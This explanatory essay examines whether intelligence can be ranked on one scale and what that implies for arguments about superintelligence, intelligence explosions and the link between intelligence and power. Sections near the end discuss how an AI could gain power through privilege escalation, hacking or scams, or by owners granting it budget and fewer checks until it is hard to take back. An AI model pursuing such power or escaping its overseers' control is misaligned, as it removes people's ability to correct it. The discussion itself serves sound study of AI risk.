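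Real results are usually correlated, not independent. In the extreme case, the machine wins either all 20 or none, and its chance of winning all 20 is 95%. If results are positively correlated, the chance would usually be between 36% and 95%.

Near-dominance is much easier to achieve. Even with independent results, the machine has a 92% chance of winning at least 18 of the 20 tasks. This may be why Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest.

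Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all the environments a computer could simulate. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, with one opening the left door and the other the right, some environment will reward the first forever and give the second nothing, and another will do the opposite. One agent can dominate another only over a limited set of tasks, so anyone who claims that AI could be better than people at everything needs to specify what "everything" includes.

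### Ranks and amounts

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, the weights and the resulting ranking, we could not say that one mind was twice as intelligent as another. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis explains why by comparing three kinds of scale.

An ordinal scale, such as IQ, gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps. The difference between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same as between 20 °C and 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because 0 °C is the freezing point of water, not the absence of heat. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, which has a true zero as well as equal steps. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, 10 °C and 20 °C are 283 and 293, so the second is only about 4% hotter.

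A benchmark score counts correct answers, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. If someone gets six questions right on a mathematics test and you get four, they are probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better. The two extra questions might be slightly harder than the rest, or they might require years of further study.

Chess comes closer to having a ratio scale. One standard method assigns each player a strength, and doubling it doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of beating a person have no limit, and few would say they are infinitely better at chess. Lewis points out that they win largely because they never make a clear mistake.

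The evaluation organisation METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. This is a real quantity with a true zero. Two earlier versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that update would have added 426 minutes' worth, more than all previous progress in AI. If each doubling counts as an equal step instead, the update was only 1.3 steps, while going from one minute to 293 had taken more than eight. Both scales use the same measurements and rank the models in the same order, but they give very different rates of progress.

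Legg and Hutter's measure runs from 0 to 1, but it is not a ratio scale, because zero does not mean a complete lack of intelligence. Some environments reward every agent regardless of what it does, so even an agent that tried to fail would score above zero. Leike and Hutter note that one can choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly ½. Every agent scores below 1, so on that version of the scale no possible mind could be "twice as intelligent" as one that acts at random.

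Temperature was once in a similar position. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly about the size of a degree, and scientists settled on a true scale only after a long period of improving the theory and the instruments. Lewis thinks the same could happen for intelligence, but doubts that it will be quick or easy. Until then, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing samples of different models' work side by side, instead of combining everything into one number.

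## Whether arguments for superintelligence need a single dimension

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel that it makes no sense to predict that machines will become far more intelligent than people, because there is no uniquely correct way to rank all minds. Several other writers still make this prediction, but without relying on a single scale.

### Kelly's case

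Kelly compares the single scale of intelligence to the mistaken idea that evolution is a ladder, with fish near the bottom and people at the top. Every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. Kelly thinks a ladder of intelligence is just as mistaken. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

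Kelly expects AI systems to exceed people in many ways, but no single system to do so in every way. Similarly, after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. Kelly also argues that human minds are not general, because they evolved to help one species survive on this planet. Kelly therefore predicts hundreds of "extra-human" kinds of mind instead of superhuman ones, but concedes that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence.

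The comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because cheetahs are much faster than tortoises even though both have equally long lines of ancestors. The squirrel is a better example, since people do not outperform even squirrels at every mental task. But few would infer that people and squirrels are equally intelligent, or that neither can be called more intelligent than the other.

### Specialists and generalists

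*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, defends Kelly's claim that human minds are not general. It argues that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better.

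Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are answering different questions, and the reply seems right about what people can do in practice.

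Goldfeder and colleagues also think that AI should specialise. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks. Training on several tasks at once can also cause "negative transfer", where learning one task makes the system worse at another. They doubt that an AI asked both to fold proteins and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

None of this counts against superhuman AI, which is their goal. They want a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do. Like Kelly, they compare a general machine with a specialised one, but superintelligence requires only that a machine beat people. Suppose a person scores 20 out of 100 on each of ten tasks. Ten specialised programs each score 100 on a different task and zero on the rest, and a general program scores 60 on all ten. The general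 program loses to a specialist at every task but beats the person at all ten.

The line between a generalist and a team of specialists is also blurred. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network. A user of such a model still sees one system that can do many things.

They propose to measure AI by how fast it learns new tasks. Like Chollet's measure, this depends on which tasks are included. They include only tasks with "utility" but leave others to define utility.

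### Better at two thousand things

The computer scientist Ed Felten answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions, but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes many skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because each is far better at all of those skills.

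This idea, called dominance, refutes Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it does not show that any machine will dominate people. Felten expects machines to overtake people in one dimension after another, with a long period in which machines are better at some things and people at others. One reader objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder but have no such list for intelligence.

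Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one mind can be smarter than another without being better at everything. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who composes better music than their sister but writes worse novels. They see no obvious way to say which of the two is smarter. But if one were better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, they think it would seem silly to insist that the two are equally smart.

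The number two thousand depends on how finely one divides the skills, just as a test designer can change a ranking by splitting one task into two. A single missing skill can also matter a great deal if every plan requires it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument that doesn't rely on counting skills. They say that to judge AI's practical impact, we need only ask whether it will surpass people at skills of immense practical importance.

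That question makes sense even if intelligence has many dimensions. But anyone who answers yes has to say which skills they mean and give evidence about each.

### Intelligence and strength

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), Scott Alexander offers a reason to expect such skills to improve together by comparing intelligence to physical strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" means that Tyson would win at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other things. The single word "stronger" can cover all of these because the abilities usually go together. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein is clearly more intelligent than a toddler, but not clearly more or less intelligent than Beethoven.

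On this view, a word like "strength" is useful only while the abilities it covers are correlated. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights, we could reasonably drop the word. Alexander gives the correlation between scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, as 0.72. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is similar, at 0.76.

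That comparison makes intelligence look a little more unified than it is, because two hands are nearly the same body part and 0.72 is well above the average correlation between human mental tests. Alexander's other example, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, is more balanced. Kasparov reportedly scored 135 on an IQ test, which is lower than one would expect from the best player in the world, though still surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess.

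A more serious problem is that people's abilities are correlated partly because people share much the same design. Almost everyone has working vision, long-term memory and a grasp of language. AI systems may have none of these in common, so it is hard to say whether a language model is more intelligent than a self-driving car. A language model might pass a written exam on the rules of football but be unable to kick a ball.

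Alexander can reply that the abilities of AI systems also have shared causes, since more computing power and training data improve many abilities at once, much as good health strengthens every muscle. OpenAI's strategy of building ever larger models worked better than attempts to program in an understanding of grammar or vision. The strong general factor in benchmark scores supports this reply for language models, though not for every possible machine.

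The analogy therefore works well for comparing an old language model with a new one. Comparing a language model with a person is more like comparing Tyson with a forklift, which can lift far more but cannot box. As the forklift gains abilities, it becomes more and more reasonable to call it stronger than Tyson, though there may be no exact moment when this becomes true.

Alexander also uses strength to explain the intelligence explosion. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Anyone strong enough to get the steroids can become stronger still. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at designing computer chips could help build a more capable AI. Alexander says the example shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

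### An intelligence explosion without intelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers sets out more exactly what an intelligence explosion requires. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first gives an argument that does assume a single scale:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, meaning AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

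Each premise is conditional on nothing getting in the way, such as a war or a decision to stop. The third also depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total increase never reaches 22%.

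Whether the gains are proportionate depends on the scale. Suppose four successive machines, each designed by the one before, score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each scores ten times as high as its designer, so the thesis holds. If we instead score the same machines by counting the zeros, they get 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second machine now scores twice as high as the first, but the third scores only 50% higher than the second, so the thesis is false on this scale.

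Chalmers acknowledges this problem and limits the argument to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence. But people's intuitions differ. Hofstadter, for example, objected to where Yudkowsky placed Einstein.

Chalmers then restates the argument without intelligence. It needs one ability, *G*, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. It also needs an ability we care about, *H*, which could be anything from scientific research to waging war. *G* might be programming ability, for example, and *H* some kind of reasoning. Let *G*′ be the highest level of *G* that a system can build into another system. The premises are then:

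1. People can create a system with more *G* than they have. After that, whenever one system has more *G* than another, its *G*′ is higher by at least the same proportion.
2. For any level of *H*, there is some level of *G* high enough to guarantee it.

If both are true and nothing gets in the way, *G* grows without limit and *H* grows with it. *H* need not grow as fast as *G*. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold increase in *H* requires a thousandfold increase in *G*. If *G* grew by 10% per generation, that would take 73 generations, instead of the 49 needed if *H* grew in proportion to *G*.

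Chalmers also shows that the premises can be weaker. They need to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as the explosion requires. *G* need not bring *H* directly if it brings the ability to create systems with *H*. For instance, a brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but might be able to design happy machines.

This largely answers Kelly, because the argument no longer requires ranking squirrels, people and machines. But it still treats *G* as a single quantity and compares amounts of it, so the rescaling problem still applies. Programming ability is also a collection of skills, which may not all improve at the same rate.

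### Does the ability to design machines improve itself?

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He argues that Turing differed relatively little from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while an average person would design nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad finds two faults with this example. It comes from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns will stay high over many generations. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, becoming more intelligent does not reliably make someone a better designer.

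Restating the argument in terms of design ability avoids this second fault, but then the example no longer supports it. As Thorstad says, it is not clear that Turing's machines could design anything, or that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers accepts that the argument for an intelligence explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he has no conclusive case for that thesis. He also describes a parody suggested by an audience member, in which a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher would also be better at training teachers, who would train still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, probably because teachers can't change the capacity of their pupils' brains. Engineers can change the capacity of a machine, so the case for an AI explosion is stronger, but the form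 of the argument alone does not guarantee one.

### When abilities come apart

If intelligence has many dimensions, *G* and *H* may not stay linked, which is a problem for Chalmers's second premise. Suppose AI companies concentrate on programming because it speeds up their own research. If persuasion improved half as fast as programming, it would still reach any given level eventually. But if it improved alongside programming for a while and then stopped, because further progress required long practice with real people, the second premise would be false.

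We cannot predict from past scores which of these will happen, because a ceiling has no effect until a system reaches it. Chalmers calls how strongly abilities are linked a "substantive open question", but he expects enough of them to be linked to make an intelligence explosion interesting.

Uneven progress could also stop *G* from growing. Thorstad points out that if engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. AI research includes many kinds of work, so the slowest could limit overall progress.

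Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this into a mathematical model. Earlier models often treated research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do a share *α* of them, and people do the rest. However much work AI does on its share, total research can grow by at most a factor of

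(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. It is zero if every task is needed in a fixed proportion. Tadepalli's central estimate is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Greatest possible increase if *σ* = 0 | Greatest possible increase if *σ* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
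| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

Thorstad's example matches the middle column. The right column shows that a bottleneck can be much less severe if people can work around it.

Raising this ceiling helps only if AI does enough work to approach it. If computing power is fixed, AI must get more research out of the same computers. An explosion therefore requires both the ceiling and this efficiency to more than double each time total research effort doubles. From past trends, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort doubles the ceiling 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times.

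Efficiency is barely above the threshold, and the data are poor. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

To estimate the ceiling, Tadepalli assumes that each model can do every task up to a certain length, measured in human working time, and none that is longer. Kelly would reject this simplification, which puts all research tasks on a single dimension. Some quick jobs in the Remote Labor Index were hard for AI. If some short research tasks are also very hard for AI, the share of research tasks it cannot do will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

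The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that sceptics think this need will limit progress, because researchers eventually have to test their ideas. Kelly likewise argues that inventing new minds takes data and trial and error as well as thought. These are reasons to doubt that an explosion would be fast or go far, but they do not make the idea incoherent.

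### Curves of intelligence over time

Arguments from a curve are in more trouble. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a common kind of model, in which the growth of an AI's ability *A* depends on its current level:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what *A* should stand for. Many recent models avoid the problem by using computing efficiency for *A*, but Ord points out that they describe an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion.

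The choice matters because the same machines can produce very different curves. Here *B* is another measure of the same ability, equal to 1 − 1/*A*:

| Time in years | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |

On the first scale, ability rises without limit as the end of the year approaches, while on the second it rises in a straight line towards 1. Both scales put the machines in the same order, so we cannot tell from the ranking alone whether there has been an explosion.

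Some claims about growth do not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Ord shows that if each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to produce the next, even a week, only a finite number of generations can exist by any given date. *A* therefore cannot become infinite by then, however much each generation improves on the last. This argument needs only a count of generations and a measure of time, not a unit of intelligence.

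Growth curves for a specific measure can also be useful. In 2017, Kelly found exponential growth in the resources that went into AI but not in its performance. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, doubling about every 131 days since 2023 according to the figures Tadepalli uses. Extending that curve is a reasonable way to guess when AI will complete week-long software tasks, though the trend may change. Using it to predict growth in "intelligence" needs a further argument. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

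Without a single scale, nobody can predict the date of superintelligence by extending a curve of intelligence, or say that a machine will be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse. It still makes sense to predict that machines will surpass people at nearly every important task, or that AI systems that are better at AI research will build systems that are better still. Those predictions depend on how particular abilities improve and how closely those abilities are linked.

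## The difference between intelligence and power

Even if machines surpass people at nearly every important task, they may not have more power than people. Whether they would depends partly on what "intelligence" means. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining it much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve your goals in many domains. The person he was talking to replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

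If we instead define intelligence as skill with abstract problems, such as proving theorems or mentally rotating shapes, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

If intelligence means achieving goals, a high rank brings power by definition, but proving the Riemann hypothesis does not show that a machine has a high rank. If intelligence means skill with abstract problems, the proof is good evidence of a high rank, but the claim that this skill brings power needs a separate argument. An argument fails if it uses the second definition to show that superintelligence is coming and the first to show that it would be in control.

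Patel does not deny that AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives. But companies mostly make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that skill at those tasks has much to do with power.

### Separating a mind from its position

Stalin stays at the top of the list even if we revise the first definition to count only what a mind adds to its starting position, so that a king gets no credit for inheriting a throne. Stalin was a cobbler's son who came to rule the Soviet Union.

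Judging intelligence by power also gives people credit for luck. Suppose 1,024 equally able people compete for one office in a knockout contest, and a coin toss decides each match. Somebody will win ten matches in a row and look extraordinary, despite being no more able than the people who lost in the first round. Stalin surely had unusual abilities, but we cannot rerun history to see how often he would have gained power.

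A further problem is that a powerful office multiplies the effect of its holder's skill. Imagine that Clara and David are equally good at managing public money, and each gets 10% more value out of any budget than a typical official would. Emil gets only 2% more. This is what each would add in two different jobs:

| | As finance minister (budget of $1 billion) | As town treasurer (budget of $1 million) |
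|---|---|---|
| Clara | $100 million | $100,000 |
| David | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Emil | $20 million | $20,000 |

Suppose we measure what an official adds by subtracting what a typical official would achieve in the same office. If David is a finance minister and Clara is an equally skilled town treasurer, David adds a thousand times as much as Clara. If Emil, who is less skilled than either of them, replaces David, he still adds 200 times as much as Clara. Subtraction alone therefore does not remove the effect of the office.

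A better solution is to compare people across the same set of positions. In either column, Clara and David tie, and both add five times as much as Emil. Legg and Hutter's formula does this by testing every agent in the same environments. By their measure, Stalin would rank high only if he would also have done well in a great many other situations, most of them nothing like Soviet politics.

However, someone still has to choose the positions and decide how much each counts. Skill may also fail to carry over from one position to another. Jaegle (2022) argues that an agent's performance generally changes when its context does, so intelligence belongs to the agent and its context together. Clara might get her 10% by knowing every builder in town, and add almost nothing in a ministry where the main job is persuading parliament. We could still learn something about her from her average over many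 positions, but not how well she would do in a particular one.

The same model can also have much more power in one job than in another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars.

Pratto (2020) describes power as a combination of a person's capacity and what their environment makes possible. In the table, each row is a level of capacity, each column is an environment, and each entry is the power that results from the two. This leaves open whether a mind with great capacity tends to get itself into a better environment.

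### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think the word "intelligence" confuses discussion of AI. They instead use the terms "capability" and "power", where power is the ability to change one's environment. They argue that human power comes from tools and accumulated knowledge, not from biology. People today are in effect "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before modern technology, although their brains have hardly changed.

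Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool of this kind. They think people can keep control of very capable systems by monitoring and auditing them and by following the principle of "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of their view, controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work.

Their historical argument is that people had human brains for a very long time before they had much technology. This shows that a human brain is not enough for great power, but not that intelligence matters little. Chimpanzees have never built up a body of technology like ours, so some human mental abilities were probably necessary. AI systems also don't start from nothing, because they learn from much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate.

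### Authority, cooperation and money

Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. The president of the United States is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government that gives the president authority legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give a misleading picture of power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

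*Intelligence as privilege escalation* describes much of the power people hold as "keyholder" power. A billionaire can move a fortune with a signature because banks and companies recognise it. A cleverer stranger who wrote the same signature would be committing forgery. The billionaire's power depends on a personal quality that is useful only because other people have agreed to respond to it.

Even someone with enormous authority depends on other people's cooperation. *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (Adam Elkus, The New Atlantis, 2023) gives the example of Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it largely in secret and needed to know which Ukrainians would fight and which would collaborate. Informants, spies and senior officers all had reasons to pass on what their superiors wanted to hear, so Putin badly underestimated the resistance. A better reasoner might have realised that the reports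 were unreliable, but that alone would not have shown which Ukrainians would fight.

*intelligence as privilege escalation* suggests that, in most situations, power grows roughly in proportion to the power one already has. For example, a brilliant investor who starts with $1 million and earns 20% a year gains $200,000 in the first year, while a mediocre one who starts with $1 billion and earns 5% gains $50 million. At these rates, the brilliant investor needs about 52 years to catch up.

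### Information and time

Some information is impossible to work out by reasoning. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ possible random passwords made of 20 letters and digits. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would take about 11 quadrillion years, on average, to find the right one. A brilliant mind has no better way of guessing, because a random password has no pattern to discover, so the mind would have to trick the owner or find a flaw in the software.

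Science also depends on information that people have to go out and get. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), considers what limits a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. If an air force has no spare planes, hiring more pilots does not help. In the same way, extra intelligence does not help much when something else is in short supply. Amodei lists five such limits, and suggests ways round some of them:

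| Limit | Example | Possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take time | Develop methods that do not need live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little data to choose between theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems are very hard to predict | None suggested |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and rules for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
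| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In chaotic systems, the returns to extra ability can shrink quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days, and measurements a million times more accurate by only about twenty.

Returns to intelligence can also be high. Scientists have known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that enough talented researchers could make discoveries of this importance at least ten times as fast. In the short run other limits would hold the researchers back, but over time they would find ways round many of them.

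In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They criticise people who stop there instead of asking whether trials could be faster.

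Narayanan and Kapoor link to Amodei's essay as an example of a view that, they say, often ignores such bottlenecks. This is unfair to Amodei, who discusses clinical trials at some length. Their disagreement with him is about how fast the bottlenecks will ease. Their main historical example is electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign them. AI could help people with such redesigns, but people would still have to agree to them and pay for them.

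### Can intelligence acquire the rest?

People often get money, allies and data by thinking, so a sufficiently intelligent machine might be able to get them too. *intelligence as privilege escalation* takes its title from a term in computer security for gaining access that nobody meant to grant. Elkus mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that hackers and scammers have stolen huge sums and broken into important systems using only the internet.

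The essay suggests that a machine far ahead of everyone else could make a very large jump in power, though probably no individual has made such a drastic and rapid jump since people invented money and offices. The rise of humans over other animals is an imperfect guide to what a superintelligence could do, because it would have to deal with bank accounts, passwords and laws, which didn't exist when humans overtook other animals.

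AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that, within two to ten years, AI will begin improving itself and become so capable that claims about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because limits other than intelligence will remain.

One reader of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can be confident that most of these limits are unavoidable, because AI could put far more intellectual work into getting round them than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Another reader thought that humanlike robots would be enough to make experiments at least ten times faster. The first reader is right that our failure to get round a limit does not prove it is permanent. But this is only a reason for uncertainty. It is not evidence that a way round exists,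 and in the password and weather examples extra thinking helps very little.

Intelligence could bring great power if a machine had the skills people use to gain money and support. Current systems are much better at mathematics than at running a shop. The machine would also need something to start with, such as internet access, some money or people willing to listen. After that, each gain would have to make the next one easier, and the machine's opponents would have to respond too slowly to stop it. As Elkus points out, people would be able to defend themselves with their own AI. The machine would therefore also have to be well ahead of other machines.

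An AI might not have to outwit anyone, because people may give it power willingly. Patel expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everybody. If an AI manager makes good decisions, the firm's owners have a reason to give it a larger budget and fewer checks. They could take this authority back as long as courts, banks and employees still followed their instructions, but that might become expensive if the firm could no longer run without the AI.

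Greater power for AI need not mean less power for people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. An AI that learned to cure a disease would gain the power to do something new, and its patients would probably gain power too. An AI that controlled an army, by contrast, would have power over people.

### Nations and individuals

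Patel also argues that intelligence brings more power to groups than to individuals, citing the economist Garett Jones. An individual's IQ correlates only modestly with income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Jones attributes this to spillovers, the benefits that one person's intelligence brings to others. More intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and can organise projects as complex as making semiconductors. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him.

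The difference between the two correlations is not, by itself, evidence of spillovers. Suppose people's incomes depend slightly on their own ability and mostly on luck, so that income and ability correlate at 0.3. Good and bad luck cancel out in the average for a country of millions. If countries differ only in average ability, their average incomes will correlate almost perfectly with it, even if nobody benefits from having able neighbours.

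A better test is to compare the gains for individuals with the gains for countries. Suppose a person with ten extra IQ points earns 10% more than others in the same country. If a country whose average is ten points higher is also 10% richer, there is no sign of spillovers. If it is 60% richer, the difference could come from the spillovers Jones describes, or from a third factor, such as good government, that raises both income and test scores.

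The data on national IQ are also poor. The best-known figures come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 published estimates for 185 countries. They had no test results for more than half of these and filled the gaps using figures from neighbouring countries. Critics object that many of the other estimates come from small or unrepresentative samples, and that a test may not measure the same thing in countries where people have had very different schooling.

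Even with accurate scores, we would not know whether higher scores make a country richer or the other way around. Richer countries can afford better schools and food, which may raise test scores. Average scores rose a lot within a few generations during the twentieth century, so a country's average is not a fixed cause of its wealth.

Jones's general idea does not depend on these figures. Inventors usually receive only a small part of what their inventions are worth to others, so a society can gain much more from its most able members than they do. If that is right, the incomes and careers of very intelligent people understate how much intelligence can change the world.

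## How ability relates to income, office and achievement

The argument from genius starts from the observation that very intelligent people seldom have exceptional power. That could be because intelligence does little to help people succeed, or because very intelligent people are rare. Researchers have compared the test scores and later careers of more than a million people, and the results help distinguish between these explanations.

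### What able people go on to achieve

Researchers found no score beyond which greater ability stopped being useful, contrary to the common belief that it stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of about 120. They used four long-term studies in the United States and Britain that followed 48,558 people, the earliest group from 1957, and recorded their ability in youth and their later work, education, health and social lives. Greater ability went with better results on most of these measures. Nearly all the relationships were close to a straight line or close to zero, and allowing the lines to curve explained only another 0.1% of the variance on average.

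Ability explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variance, depending on the outcome (correlations of about 0.04 to 0.5).

Even a sample of 48,558 contains few extremely able people. If scores follow the normal curve, about 65 would be above +3 SD and only one or two above +4 SD. Researchers therefore have to search for such people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth does this by giving young adolescents a university admissions test meant for much older students. According to a column by Simon Kuper in the NZ Herald, people in the top 0.01% of ability earn doctorates at about 50 times the usual rate. If 1% of the population earns a doctorate, about half of this group does.

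A doctorate brings little power, however, and Kuper thinks many brilliant people don't want much power. They are unusually common in research, engineering, law and programming, and often care more about their subject than about money. Some may have little power because they never tried to get it.

The psychologist Lewis Terman began an earlier search in California in the 1920s. He selected about 1,500 children, most with IQs of 135 or more, and followed them through life. Many had successful careers, but none won a Nobel Prize. Terman's team also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez but rejected them because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in physics.

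This story is weak evidence that IQ doesn't matter for great achievement, though people often use it that way. Suppose one child in a million eventually wins a Nobel Prize, and all the winners come from the top 1% in IQ. Each child in the top 1% then has a one in 10,000 chance of winning, so we would expect only 0.15 winners among 1,500 of them. Terman's group would probably have had no winners even if a high IQ were essential. The two rejected boys do show that a childhood test score is a poor way to rule anyone out.

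### How able high earners are

Unlike the studies so far, which follow able people to see what became of them, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, looked at how able successful people were. Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service at 18 or 19. Keuschnigg and colleagues linked the scores of about 59,000 men to their later wages, which they followed for 11 years around the age of 40 (passage quoted in Wash Park Prophet, 2023).

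Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income, though they earned twice as much as those in the top 2–3%. Ability also levelled off among men in the most prestigious occupations, but less clearly.

A man's income was some evidence of his ability, since a man earning €70,000 was probably well above average. But learning that he earned €200,000 instead would not have been a reason to think him any cleverer. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, therefore went a little too far when it announced that one cannot infer high intelligence from high income.

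The University of Amsterdam (2023) points out that the results cover only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills. Wages may also be a poor measure of success at the very top, where people can earn a lot from companies they own.

The Swedish test also has a low ceiling. The military reports scores from 1 to 9, and everyone above +1.75 SD gets a 9, so a very good engineer and the most able person in the country get the same score. The scores therefore can't show whether the highest earners included more extremely able men than the group below them.

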